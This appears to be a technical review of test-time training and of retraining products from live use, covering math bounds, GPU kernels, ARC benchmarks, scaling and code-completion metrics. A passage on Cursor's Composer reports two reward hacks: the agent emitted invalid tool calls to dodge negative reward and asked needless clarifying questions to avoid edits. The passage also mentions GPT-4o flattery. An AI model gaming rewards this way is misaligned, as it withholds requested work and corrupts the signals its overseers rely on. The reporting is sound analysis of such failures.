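| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.9610 (AI) | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| AtCoder contest 39 (higher) | 566,997 (human) | 554,171 | 567,062 |
| AtCoder contest 58 (higher) | 848,373,282 (AI) | 772,429,752 | 848,414,228 |
| MLA-Decode kernel, first test machine (microseconds, lower) | 1,654 (human) | 2,286 | 1,669 |
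| Denoising cell data, Tabula set (higher) | 0.64 (human) | 0.65 | 0.73 |

A kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor. TriMul is an operation inside AlphaFold, the protein-structure model, and programmers had competed to write the fastest kernel for it. The trained model's kernel was 15 per cent faster than the best human entry on Nvidia's H100 chip. On the older A100 it took less than half as long as the best human entry, although the reward had measured speed only on the H100.

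Erdős's overlap problem is to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal-sized sets, A and B, so that the most common difference a − b, with a from A and b from B, occurs as few times as possible. With the numbers 1 to 4, the split {1, 2} and {3, 4} produces the difference −2 twice, while {1, 4} and {2, 3} produces no difference more than once. As n grows, the lowest possible maximum count approaches a fixed fraction of n, and nobody knows that fraction exactly. Any good construction gives an upper bound on it.

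AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches with frozen Gemini models, had lowered the bound from 0.380927 to 0.380924. The frozen gpt-oss-120b then broke that record through repeated sampling alone, reaching 0.380906. Training brought the bound to 0.380876, so about three-eighths of the total improvement over AlphaEvolve required no weight updates.

TTT-Discover set no record on several tasks. It fell short of AlphaEvolve on the second autocorrelation inequality, a mathematics problem. It matched the best known results for packing 26 or 32 circles into a square to maximize their total radius. Its kernels for MLA-Decode, an operation in DeepSeek's models, were slightly slower than the best human entry on all three test machines. It won AtCoder contest 39 by 65 points in 567,000, but it started from another AI system's program that would already have placed fifth.

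### How much of the gain comes from the weights?

The comparison between 5,390 and 1,161 microseconds involves two differences. The trained model changed its weights and built on earlier solutions, while every frozen sample started from scratch. Yuksekgonul and colleagues separated their effects in further TriMul runs, timed in microseconds on their own equipment.

| | Starting from scratch | Building on earlier solutions |
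|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights | 5,352 | 2,061 |
| Trained weights | 5,274 | 1,203 |

Building on earlier solutions made the frozen model's best kernel 2.6 times as fast. Adding training made the best kernel another 1.7 times as fast, which is the better estimate of what the new weights contributed. The trained model passed the human record, which the frozen model never reached. Without earlier solutions to build on, training achieved almost nothing.

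The objective also mattered. When the researchers kept the archive but trained for the average reward, the best kernel took 1,986 microseconds, hardly better than with frozen weights. Each of these figures comes from a single run, so luck may explain part of any difference.

*CURIO* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides a check on that because it averages three runs per method. It reran TTT-Discover on Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters and compared it with four kinds of search that keep the model's weights frozen. Across six mathematical tasks, TTT-Discover beat every frozen method in 11 of the 12 combinations of task and model size, often by very little. On Erdős's problem, the 8-billion-parameter model reached 0.380995 with training and 0.381002 with the best frozen search.

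In the remaining case, a problem about matrices of ones and minus ones, search with a frozen model did better. With the 14-billion-parameter model, SimpleTES, which runs several lines of attempts in parallel and refines the best, scored 0.5902, and TTT-Discover scored 0.5864. SimpleTES also scored higher with the 8-billion-parameter model at denoising, which means removing measurement noise from records of gene activity in single cells. It scored 0.7118 on the Tabula data, against 0.6468 for the trained model. With the 14-billion-parameter model, TTT-Discover was slightly ahead at denoising. The paper doesn't report how much the runs varied, so the narrowest of these differences may be due to chance.

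The same work suggests that TTT-Discover narrows its search too early. Feng, Yu and colleagues added a curiosity bonus. A small network predicts how each token will change the model's internal state, and the model earns extra reward when the prediction is wrong for a token that was not the model's first choice. The bonus improved the average result on five of the six mathematical tasks at every model size. In the most striking case, a 235-billion-parameter model's score on the matrix problem rose from 0.7846 to 0.9284.

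### AlphaProof's easier versions of a hard problem

TTT-Discover depends on being able to score partial progress, such as a kernel that runs slightly faster than the last one. A proof is either valid or not, so if every attempt fails, the model has nothing to learn from. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes how AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, gets around this problem. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A network with 3 billion parameters suggests the next steps, and a search program explores the possible sequences.

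When search fails to solve a problem, a Gemini model writes hundreds of thousands of variants, including simpler versions, more general ones, and intermediate results that might help. A copy of the network then attempts the original problem and its variants together, and trains on every proof or disproof that Lean accepts. It can learn from the easy variants it solves while it still can't solve the original problem. Hubert and colleagues call this test-time RL too, but it involves no voting.

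At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved problems 1, 2 and 6 after two to three days of such training on each. Only five human contestants had solved problem 6. Specialists had first translated the problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof failed on both combinatorics problems, and a separate system solved the geometry one. Together, the two systems scored 28 points out of 42, which matched a silver medal.

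The paper also reports the share solved of 258 past non-geometry Olympiad problems and of 189 problems from the Putnam, an American competition for undergraduates. A TPU is one of Google's AI chips.

| Average compute per problem | Olympiad | Putnam |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Test-time RL, 50 TPU days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Test-time RL, 500 TPU days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

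Test-time RL solved about 15 percentage points more of the Olympiad problems than the longest search, and about 17 percentage points more of the Putnam problems. But it used 1,000 times as much compute, so the comparison is far from compute-matched.

Going from two minutes of search to 12 hours multiplied the compute by 360 and added 10.5 points on the Olympiad set and 11.5 on the Putnam set. As a rough extrapolation, if search had kept gaining at the same rate with every doubling of compute, another thousandfold increase would have taken it to about 56 and 53 per cent, not far below what training achieved. Search may well flatten out before then, and Hubert and colleagues hold that training often finds proofs that more search would not, but their longest reported search stopped at 12 TPU hours.

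### Training only the model that gives advice

TTT-Discover has to train the large model that writes the code. In *Evolving in Thought Space* (October 2026), Jiang, Qu and colleagues split the work between two models. In their method, Guidance-TTT, a small model reads a summary of an earlier solution and its score, then writes a few sentences proposing a change. A large model with frozen weights turns the proposal into a complete program. A verifier scores the program, and only the small model trains on the score, using the same kind of exponential objective as TTT-Discover.

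Guidance-TTT used Qwen3 models with 8 or 14 billion parameters as advisers and a much stronger open model, GLM-5.2, to write the code. Each run had 30 steps, with 128 attempts per step. On a puzzle about packing irregular pieces onto a board, Guidance-TTT scored 91.89 out of 100, above the best human score of 89.10.

A run with the same two models, but with the adviser also frozen, isolates the effect of training the adviser's weights. That run scored 84.85 on the packing puzzle, so training added seven points. Training helped much less on TriMul, where the best kernel took 1,257 microseconds with a frozen 8-billion-parameter adviser and 1,226 with a trained one. In a variant where a trained adviser also saw a summary of a second earlier solution, the time fell to 1,167 microseconds, but the packing score dropped to 82.12. On TriMul, training therefore helped no more than this change to the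 prompt did.

Jiang and colleagues also trained the 8-billion-parameter model to write whole programs by itself. It scored 41.63 on the packing puzzle, and its best TriMul kernel took 9,665 microseconds. Practising on a single problem did not make up for the model being too weak to write the code.

### What single-problem training costs

Yuksekgonul and colleagues estimate that a TTT-Discover run costs about $500 on a commercial training service, or two cents an attempt. They assume 25,600 attempts, each with about 3,000 tokens of prompt and 16,000 tokens of output. $500 is very little to spend on a faster kernel that thousands of machines will run, but far too much for an ordinary question to a chatbot. An operator can keep the kernel and delete the adapter, but must pay for a new run for the next problem.

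Guidance-TTT can cost less than TTT-Discover. On the packing puzzle, with gpt-oss-120b writing the code, Jiang and colleagues spent about $120 on Guidance-TTT and scored 83.19. A TTT-Discover run that trained gpt-oss-120b itself cost about $283 and scored 83.72. Guidance-TTT cost more per attempt, about three cents against one, but made only 3,840 attempts where TTT-Discover made 25,600. The saving in this comparison therefore came from needing fewer attempts, although Jiang and colleagues attribute it to leaving the large model frozen.

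AlphaProof used 500 TPU days per problem, or about 129,000 TPU days for the 258 Olympiad problems. That is more than the 80,000 used for the main RL training of the whole system. The puzzle training on ARC is at the opposite extreme, taking under a minute per puzzle.

### Have the records lasted?

Other systems have passed most of TTT-Discover's records within the year, and some of them used frozen models.

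On TriMul, Guidance-TTT with a 14-billion-parameter adviser produced a kernel that runs in 1,129 microseconds. K-Search, which uses frozen GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro models, had reached 1,131, and the best public entry as of August 2026 took 1,128. Jiang and colleagues timed all of these on one machine. TTT-Discover's kernel took 1,262 microseconds on that machine, compared with 1,161 in the original report. Because a change of software and hardware can shift a time by 9 per cent, a lead of one or two microseconds means little.

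TTT-Discover trained a model that scored 848.41 million in AtCoder contest 58. SimpleTES later scored 849.33 million with a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, and Guidance-TTT then scored 850.08 million. On denoising the Tabula data, the curiosity method of Feng, Yu and colleagues averaged 0.741 with a 235-billion-parameter model, just above TTT-Discover's 0.73.

The best upper bound on Erdős's constant has also changed. Kim and Pilanci (2026), in *AI-Assisted Discovery of Convex Relaxations via Dual Agents*, give it as 0.380871 and credit it to Together AI, a cloud-computing company. They also credit Together AI with the best bound for the first autocorrelation inequality, 1.502862, which matches TTT-Discover's to within rounding.

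These later results show that a stronger frozen model or a better search can match the gain from training an older model. They do not show that training is useless, because the systems also differ in their underlying models and budgets.

### Problems that a program can score

Each of these methods needs an answer that a program can score. A program can time a kernel, calculate the bound that a construction gives, or check a proof in Lean. TTRL uses a majority vote instead of a verifier, so it needs short final answers that a program can match. This wouldn't work for essays, because two good essays on the same question would never match word for word.

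Some mathematical problems are much easier to score than others. An upper bound on Erdős's constant needs only one example, which a computer can evaluate, but a lower bound has to hold for every possible construction, so it requires an argument. When Kim and Pilanci raised the lower bound from 0.379005 to 0.37912, they used frozen Claude models to propose and criticise mathematical constraints, and a person reviewed the reasoning before they accepted the result. Yuksekgonul and colleagues say that TTT-Discover works only with continuous rewards, and that the most important next step is to extend it to problems with sparse, all-or-nothing or uncheckable rewards.

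A score can also leave out part of what people want. Eric Sun, a biologist at MIT who reviewed the denoising program, warned that better scores on such benchmarks may not lead to new biological insight. The organisers of the TriMul competition noted that the winning kernel stores intermediate results at low precision. The rules allowed this, but it could cause numerical errors in full-scale use. The reward covered only speed and accuracy within the competition's tolerances, so training did not encourage any other improvement.

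## Do larger models gain more or less from test-time training?

Experiments on puzzles, exam questions and single problems have mostly used open models with between 1 and 120 billion parameters, which are weaker than the best models of late 2026. Their results overstate what the same methods would do for a leading model if larger models gain less from training on a task, and understate it if larger models gain more. The evidence is mixed, and much of the disagreement seems to come from differences in who supplies the right answers during training.

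### A model too small for everything it has learned

Hübotter, Wolf and colleagues (2025), in *Specialization after Generalization*, give a theoretical reason to expect smaller gains in larger models. They argue that test-time training helps even on familiar material, without new data, because today's models are still too small to represent everything they have learned accurately, since making them bigger still improves them. A released model has to divide its capacity among all the tasks it might face. Brief training on one task lets it neglect the others and handle that task more precisely.

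In this theory, concepts are recognisable features of an input, such as fur, sand or wheels in a photograph. The theory assumes that there are far more concepts than a model has internal numbers to represent them, but that any one input contains only a few. The model can therefore let several concepts share the same numbers.

Using one internal number for several concepts causes confusion. In an invented image model, for example, one number goes up for both stripes and wheel spokes, so a fixed classifier has to raise the scores of "zebra" and "bicycle" together whenever that number is high. If someone retrains the classifier on the 50 training photographs most like the test photograph, and all of them show grassland without spokes, the classifier can treat the number as a sign of stripes alone.

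In the mathematical version, there are d₁ concepts, at most s of them are active in any input, and the model has only d₂ features with which to represent them. Hübotter and colleagues construct a simple case in which the features are random mixtures of the concepts. The average squared error of the best fixed model is then

1 − d₂/d₁

With 4,096 concepts and 512 features, the error is 0.875. With 2,048 features it is 0.5, and with 4,096 it is zero. For a model trained on k examples similar to the test input, they prove that the squared error is at most of the order of

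σ² s log(d₁/s) / k

where σ² measures the noise in the examples' labels. The number of features d₂ does not appear, although the model needs enough of them to represent the few concepts that matter locally. A larger model thus reduces the fixed model's error while leaving the trained model's error much as it was, and the gap between them closes. The proof assumes that the neighbouring examples really do depend on few concepts, and that training finds a solution that uses only a few.

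### Tests on images and text

Hübotter and colleagues tested the assumption on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. An existing image model, CLIP, turned each photograph into 512 numbers, and a second network re-expressed these as 4,096 candidate concepts, with 16 active at a time. For each test photograph, they retrained only the final classifier, using the 50 most similar training photographs. Accuracy rose from 71.26 to 72.56 per cent. The original classifier had already trained on the same photographs, so the gain cannot come from new information.

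The 50 neighbours had about 180 active concepts between them. A classifier that could use only about 40 of these did just as well, which supports the idea that few concepts matter locally.

Specialising made the classifiers less accurate across the whole test set. On ImageNet, with CLIP's original numbers as input, ten of the retrained classifiers averaged 77.04 per cent, against 78.33 for the classifier before retraining. On handwritten digits, average accuracy fell from 98.57 to 36.38 per cent. An operator who discards the update after one answer avoids this loss.

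They tested the prediction about size on three kinds of model: digit recognisers with 280 to about 86,000 parameters, ImageNet classifiers with 0.4 to 6 million, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5 to 7 billion. Each language model took gradient steps on 50 passages similar to the test passage before predicting it. Test-time training helped all three kinds, but the benefit shrank as the models grew. A language model with 7 billion parameters was the largest they could train on their consumer graphics card, so they ran larger ones, up to 32 billion, only with frozen weights.

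The frozen models in the language experiment did not get the 50 passages in their prompts, so some of the benefit may have come from access to relevant text rather than from changing the weights. A larger model may already have learned more of that text.

Under the theory, the largest models can still benefit from test-time training, because the benefit depends on a model's size relative to what it has to represent, and developers usually enlarge the training data along with the model. In the image experiments, test-time training helped slightly more when the researchers used more training data. Hübotter and colleagues consider current models still too small in this sense, so they would expect a smaller but nonzero gain in frontier models.

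### Puzzles and exam questions

Results on the ARC puzzles only partly fit the prediction. Akyürek and colleagues found that larger Llama models scored higher before test-time training, but the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter versions scored the same after it, so the smaller one gained more. They tested on only 80 puzzles and describe the trend after training as "less clear". Franzen and colleagues' two models gained almost the same amount, 26.0 points with 3 billion parameters and 26.2 with 8 billion, but they came from different developers, so they differed in more than size. ARC is also a hard case for the theory, because the theory concerns familiar material and the puzzles are unfamiliar.

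TTRL rewards a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. Zuo and colleagues state that larger models benefit more because their majority votes are right more often and so give more accurate rewards. This would contradict the prediction. Their Qwen results support the claim, but their Llama results do not. The table gives average accuracy over four tests for the Qwen models and over the three mathematics tests for the Llama models, because Zuo and colleagues report only those three for the smaller Llama model.

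| Model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 23.5 | 41.0 | 17.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 31.1 | 54.9 | 23.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.8 | 48.5 | 14.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32.4 | 51.1 | 18.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.1 | 35.4 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.5 | 35.3 | 9.8 |

The two Llama models ended with similar scores, much like the smaller pair on ARC. The comparison between the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter Qwen models is also less convincing than it looks. Before test-time training, the larger model scored slightly lower than the smaller one despite having more than four times as many parameters, so its frozen score probably understated its ability. Some of its extra gain may have come from learning to finish its answers within the token limit.

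Even so, there is good reason to expect self-generated training signals to favour larger models. In TTRL, the model produces its own pseudo-labels, so a weaker model trains on less accurate ones. In Hübotter and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the correct outputs came from existing data and were equally accurate for every model.

RL also needs a mixture of successes and failures. When training simply subtracts the average reward, a model that solves a problem with probability p gets a push of 1 − p on each success and −p on each failure. The average squared push is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the model succeeds half the time but only about 0.01 when it succeeds 1 or 99 per cent of the time. On a fixed exam, the gain should therefore rise with model size at first and fall once the model answers nearly everything correctly. On harder problems, the peak would come at a larger size. This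 could reconcile some of the results, though no experiment here covers a wide enough range of sizes to show both the rise and the fall.

### Long documents and single problems

Ouyang and colleagues' test of two Qwen3 models is the best available comparison by size for training on long documents. In-Place TTT scored 2.0 points below further training alone on the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 0.4 points below it on the 4-billion-parameter model. Their own method raised the smaller model's score by 2.8 points over the released version and the larger model's by 4.1. Relative to these baselines, the larger model did better with both methods, contrary to the prediction, but two sizes are not enough to establish a trend.

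Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran TTT-Discover on single problems with both Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-120b, a model about fifteen times as large. They also ran OpenEvolve, a search program that builds on earlier solutions, using the larger model with its weights frozen.

| Problem | Qwen3-8B, trained | gpt-oss-120b, frozen, with OpenEvolve | gpt-oss-120b, frozen, 25,600 separate samples | gpt-oss-120b, trained |
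|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's overlap constant (lower is better) | 0.380932 | 0.380965 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.50525 | 1.50719 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.9472 | 0.9449 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |

After training, the small model beat the large one on all three problems when the large one used OpenEvolve, and on two when it used repeated sampling. Training seems able to make up for a large difference in size when a program can score partial progress. The OpenEvolve comparison somewhat favors the small model, because OpenEvolve's prompts grew so long that the large model had too little room to finish many of its attempts. When both models were trained, the larger one always did better.

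These figures do not show which model gained more, because Yuksekgonul and colleagues report no frozen result for Qwen3-8B. Feng, Yu and colleagues do report one for Erdős's problem, but their trained result with the same model and method is 0.380995, worse than the 0.380932 in the table. The difference between the two teams' trained results is nine times the gain that Feng, Yu and colleagues measured from training. A comparison combining figures from the two papers would therefore reflect their set-ups more than model size.

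### Small trained models against frontier models on ARC

In 2024, Chollet and colleagues expected test-time training to become the main way for language models to improve on tasks unlike those they were trained on. ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark released in 2025, tests that forecast. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) reports that the previous year's contest entries and the leading language models scored a few per cent at most when the benchmark was released.

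For a while, small systems built for the puzzles kept pace with general reasoning models. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers' report on that year's contest, gives the top three scores on hidden puzzles as 24.03, 16.53 and 12.64 per cent. The third-placed system relied on test-time training. General reasoning models scored in the low double digits while the contest was running. The winning entry cost only 20 cents per puzzle to run, according to ARC Prize, the foundation behind the contest. In 2026, Nguyen and Trinh's 4-billion-parameter model averaged 33 per cent with test-time training.

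Larger models then moved far ahead. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, records 72.9 per cent for a system that combined several models, at $38.90 per puzzle, nearly 200 times the cost of the 2025 winner. By December 2026, systems could reach such scores without an expensive online service. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22 per cent on the contest's public leaderboard, running offline for twelve hours on four modest graphics cards. The system uses an open Qwen model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to fit. Several copies of the model write programs that might reproduce each puzzle's rule, test them, and pass the results to another copy for revision. One of Frieder's chosen entries had extra RL training, but the system loaded those weights at the start of the run.

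*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won on the hidden puzzles with 91.25 per cent and that four teams passed 85 per cent. A high final score could come from test-time training, a better starting model or a better search, so Frieder's documented method is more informative here than Chen's higher score. It shows that an entry can more than double the scores of the small trained models by using a larger model to write and test programs.

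ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games that come with no rules or stated goal. The score compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number a person needs on a first attempt. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verified score by a frontier model rose from 0.51 per cent in March to 7.78 per cent in July, achieved by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

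Much of the later improvement came from the software around the models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the threefold rise to letting GPT-5.6 keep its earlier reasoning and compress its history when its context fills up. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened, and use it to plan. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35 per cent this way, and a combination of two Claude models scored about 99 per cent. The models' weights did not change.

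ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the newer GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September with the standard test software, which lets a model carry forward notes of its choosing. The same model scored 99.9 per cent with different software, called a provider adapter, and a different reasoning-effort setting, according to EconoTimes (2026). Frieder's offline system scored 75.56 per cent on the public leaderboard without training any weights on the test games. Its agents instead recorded confirmed rules and failed guesses in files.

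Chollet and colleagues' forecast has therefore not held up on their own benchmark. Models need to adapt to an unfamiliar game, but they can do so through their context windows and notes. A fair test of what weight changes add would have to keep the software and reasoning effort the same, since GPT-6 Astra's scores in the two set-ups differed by 37 points.

In mathematics, OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about whether a set of loops can cover every connection in a network exactly twice. TTT-Discover's best mathematical results improved known bounds in the third significant digit or beyond. These tasks are too different to compare directly, but a stronger general model can evidently solve kinds of problem that training a weaker model on a single problem has not solved.

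### What the frontier scores leave open

The largest models these teams trained at test time were two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model. No experiment here compares a frontier model such as GPT-6 Astra before and after training on its task, with the same software and computing budget. The high ARC scores show that a frontier model can do well on those tasks without test-time training, but not how much the training would add on a task that the model still fails.

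Extrapolating from smaller models would not fill this gap. The benefit Hübotter and colleagues measured shrank as models grew to 7 billion parameters, and in larger models it could level off at a useful size or fall to almost nothing. Zuo and colleagues found gains that rose with the size of Qwen models up to 32 billion parameters, but this trend could reverse as models have fewer wrong answers left to correct. A benchmark on which frozen models already score 99 per cent cannot answer the question either, because it leaves at most one point to gain.

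## How are products retrained from live use, and how much do they improve?

When companies retrain a product on live use, the update stays in the product after the task ends. Their published gains range from about two per cent for a coding agent to a doubling of output for a robot. In code completion, much of the gain seems to come from models making fewer unwanted suggestions rather than from new skill.

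### Composer's five-hour cycle

Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, mainly by RL in simulated programming environments. Jackson and colleagues explain why the company added training on live use. A simulation can reproduce the computer that runs Composer's commands quite closely, but it is much harder to simulate the person giving the instructions. Training on real sessions avoids the errors that a simulated user would introduce. Each cycle has five steps:

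1. Software in the editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint, over billions of tokens of use.
2. Data pipelines turn these responses into rewards. Most sessions are short, so feedback on an edit usually arrives within an hour.
3. Training adjusts all of the model's weights.
4. The new checkpoint goes through a set of tests, including Cursor's own benchmark, CursorBench.
5. If the tests show no significant regression, Cursor deploys the checkpoint behind Auto, the setting in which Cursor picks the model for the user.

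The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release four or five checkpoints in a day. The tests should catch a sudden loss of ability. Losses too small to count as significant could still add up over many releases, unless Cursor also compares each checkpoint with a fixed earlier version.

### Why old reactions go stale

Cursor first used live training on Tab, its code-completion model, which predicts a programmer's next edit. Like ordinary RL, Tab's training tries to raise the average reward of the suggestions the current model would make, according to *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026), a paper arguing that deployed RL systems should keep learning. Once training changes the weights, the records of earlier suggestions come from a different model.

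Suppose yesterday's checkpoint answered half of all requests of a certain kind with a sweeping rewrite, which most users disliked, and one update cut that share to 10 per cent. Rewrites still make up half of yesterday's records, so a second update on the same records would discourage them about five times as strongly as the model's current behaviour warrants. The model might then stop offering rewrites even to people who want them. Jackson and colleagues warn of this kind of over-optimisation when explaining why they keep their data fully or almost fully on-policy.

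Engineers can correct for the mismatch by multiplying each record's contribution to the update by the ratio of the output's probability under the new checkpoint to its probability under the old one. But that ratio is the product of the ratios for all the tokens in the output. If the new checkpoint gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability just 1 per cent higher, the ratio is 1.01^1000, or about 21,000, and one record can outweigh all the others, a problem that fresh data avoids.

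A short cycle needs heavy traffic because users' reactions are noisy, so each update needs a large batch of them. According to Behdin and colleagues, Tab handles over 400 million requests a day and completes a cycle in 1.5 to 2 hours. A product with a thousandth of that traffic would need about twelve weeks to collect as much data as Tab collects in two hours.

### What the Composer 1.5 test measured

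Cursor ran an A/B test of Composer 1.5, giving different versions to different users at the same time. Jackson and colleagues report that edits stayed in the user's code 2.28 per cent more often, users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3 per cent. If these are relative changes, an edit survival rate of 80 per cent would have risen to about 82 per cent. The company gives no starting rates, margins of error or number of users.

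The 2.28 per cent figure is the whole difference between the versions in the test. Jackson and colleagues do not say how many checkpoints or days separated those versions, so the figure should not be treated as the gain from one five-hour cycle. If every cycle added 2.28 per cent, the 144 cycles that fit in a month would make edits survive nearly 26 times as often, which is impossible for any rate that starts above 4 per cent. Some checkpoints may have added nothing or lowered the rate slightly, and the easiest improvements tend to come first.

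The three measures also do not show that Composer became better at programming. Latency can fall because a model writes less or runs fewer commands. Edits can survive more often because the model attempts fewer risky ones, as Composer began to do at one point.

### Two reward hacks and their repairs

Composer often calls tools, for example to read a file or run a command. At first, Cursor's pipeline discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer then began to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward.

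Simple RL can produce this result even though the discarded examples contribute nothing to training. On a hard task, most complete attempts earn less than the average reward, so training makes each of them less likely. Because the probabilities of all possible outputs must add up to one, some of the lost probability moves to the broken call, which training never penalises. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the examples with broken calls and counting them as failures.

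In the second hack, Composer asked clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it had not written. For example, if the reward were +1 for an edit the user keeps, −1 for one the user rejects, and 0 for a question, an edit with a 40 per cent chance of success would earn −0.2 on average. Asking a question would then score higher even if the user's instructions were perfectly clear. Cursor does want questions about ambiguous requests, but its reward function never discouraged further questions, and the share of responses containing edits would have dropped steeply if nobody had intervened. Engineers noticed the trend while monitoring that share and changed the reward.

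Jackson and colleagues argue that live training increases the risk of reward hacking but also makes a hack harder to sustain, because people with work to do reject shortcuts that could pass on a benchmark. They write that each attempt "essentially becomes a bug report". That seems right for shortcuts that annoy users, but user complaints offer no protection against shortcuts that please them, such as the flattery that followed a 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Cursor also says it found the excess questions through monitoring, not complaints.

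### Fewer suggestions, or better ones?

Behdin and colleagues report that live training led Tab to show 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and that users accepted suggestions at a 28 per cent higher rate. If both are relative changes over the same number of requests, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1 per cent (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.011).

Suppose the old model made 100 suggestions, of which users accepted 25 and rejected 75. The new one would make 79, of which users would accept about 25 and reject 54. Programmers would get about the same help with 28 per cent fewer unwanted interruptions. That is a real improvement, but it comes mostly from withholding suggestions that users would have rejected. A frozen model with a filter that hides its least promising suggestions might achieve much of the same improvement, and would be the right baseline for judging what the new weights added.

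Acceptance rates can also mislead when a product is tuned to maximise them. GitHub originally tuned its Copilot assistant this way, but explains in *The road to better completions* that this could favour a high volume of short, simple suggestions. It now also counts how many accepted characters stay in the code.

The two kinds of measure can differ widely, as they do for Tencent's CodeBuddy. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes training CodeBuddy's completion model without rewards. The system records the code a developer finally leaves where the model made its suggestion. A second language model trims that code to a sensible length, and supervised fine-tuning then trains the completion model to suggest it.

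| Users | Suggestions accepted | Share of code written by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent Cloud developers, over five months | 25.7% → 35.7% | 35.2% → 38.3% |
| External users | 25.0% → 37.6% | 36.1% → 40.6% |

In relative terms, acceptance rose by 39 and 50 per cent, while the model's share of the code rose by only 9 and 13 per cent. Part of the difference may again come from the model making fewer suggestions, because some of the training examples taught it to suggest nothing. The five-month rise also does not measure the effect of accumulating experience, because Dong and colleagues used a fixed set of 50,000 examples for most of their training and kept improving how they extracted, checked and mixed the data over those months.

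### Hearts and follow-up messages

Operators of chat products have no surviving code to count, so they need other signals. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the heart that people can attach to a response from Meta's chatbot. Only about one response in a thousand gets a heart, so Han and colleagues trained a model to predict how likely a response was to receive one. They then used its prediction as a reward in training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety.

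They tested two versions against a baseline, with at least a million prompts each. The version with a small weight on hearts received 9.7 per cent more of them, and the version with three times that weight received 28 per cent more, or roughly 97 and 280 extra hearts per million responses. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from under 1 to about 19 per cent. Helpfulness scores from a model trained on expert judgements fell by 4 and 16 per cent respectively. Each version came from one training run of a day or two, so the results cover a single round of learning from users, not a continuous loop.

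A heart does not tell the model which part of a response was good. People's next messages often do. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, published in March 2026, turn those messages into training by self-distillation, in which a model learns from a better-informed copy of itself. After the user's next message o, the same model rereads its original answer y with o added to the prompt. Each token gets the score

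A_i = log [ p(y_i | x, o, y_<i) / p(y_i | x, y_<i) ]

where x is the conversation up to that answer and y_<i is the part of the answer before token i. In one of their examples, a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet. The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user objects to the extra words. If the objection lowers the probability of the comma after "YES" from 0.6 to 0.1, the comma scores about −1.8, and training makes it less likely in future. When the next message is about something else, the two probabilities are almost equal and the model barely changes.

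Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on 14,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real exchanges with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. They used one set that other researchers had selected for signs of feedback and one random set of the same size. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B, in per cent.

| Test | Before | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferred answers) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
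| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2, mathematics and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard-v2, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

Selecting the conversations mattered, since the random set produced gains of at most 1.4 points and two slight losses. Results also differed by model. Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 in mathematics and coding, and two 7-billion-parameter Olmo models gained less than two points on every test. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the older models' logged answers halved Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score, from 37.9 to 18.9, so the useful information was in the users' replies rather than the answers.

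The same method adapted a model to one user's taste much faster. With a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, judges preferred the updated Qwen3-4B to the original in over 85 per cent of comparisons after 50 interactions. After 250 interactions, the simulated user switched to the opposite preference, and the model soon adapted.

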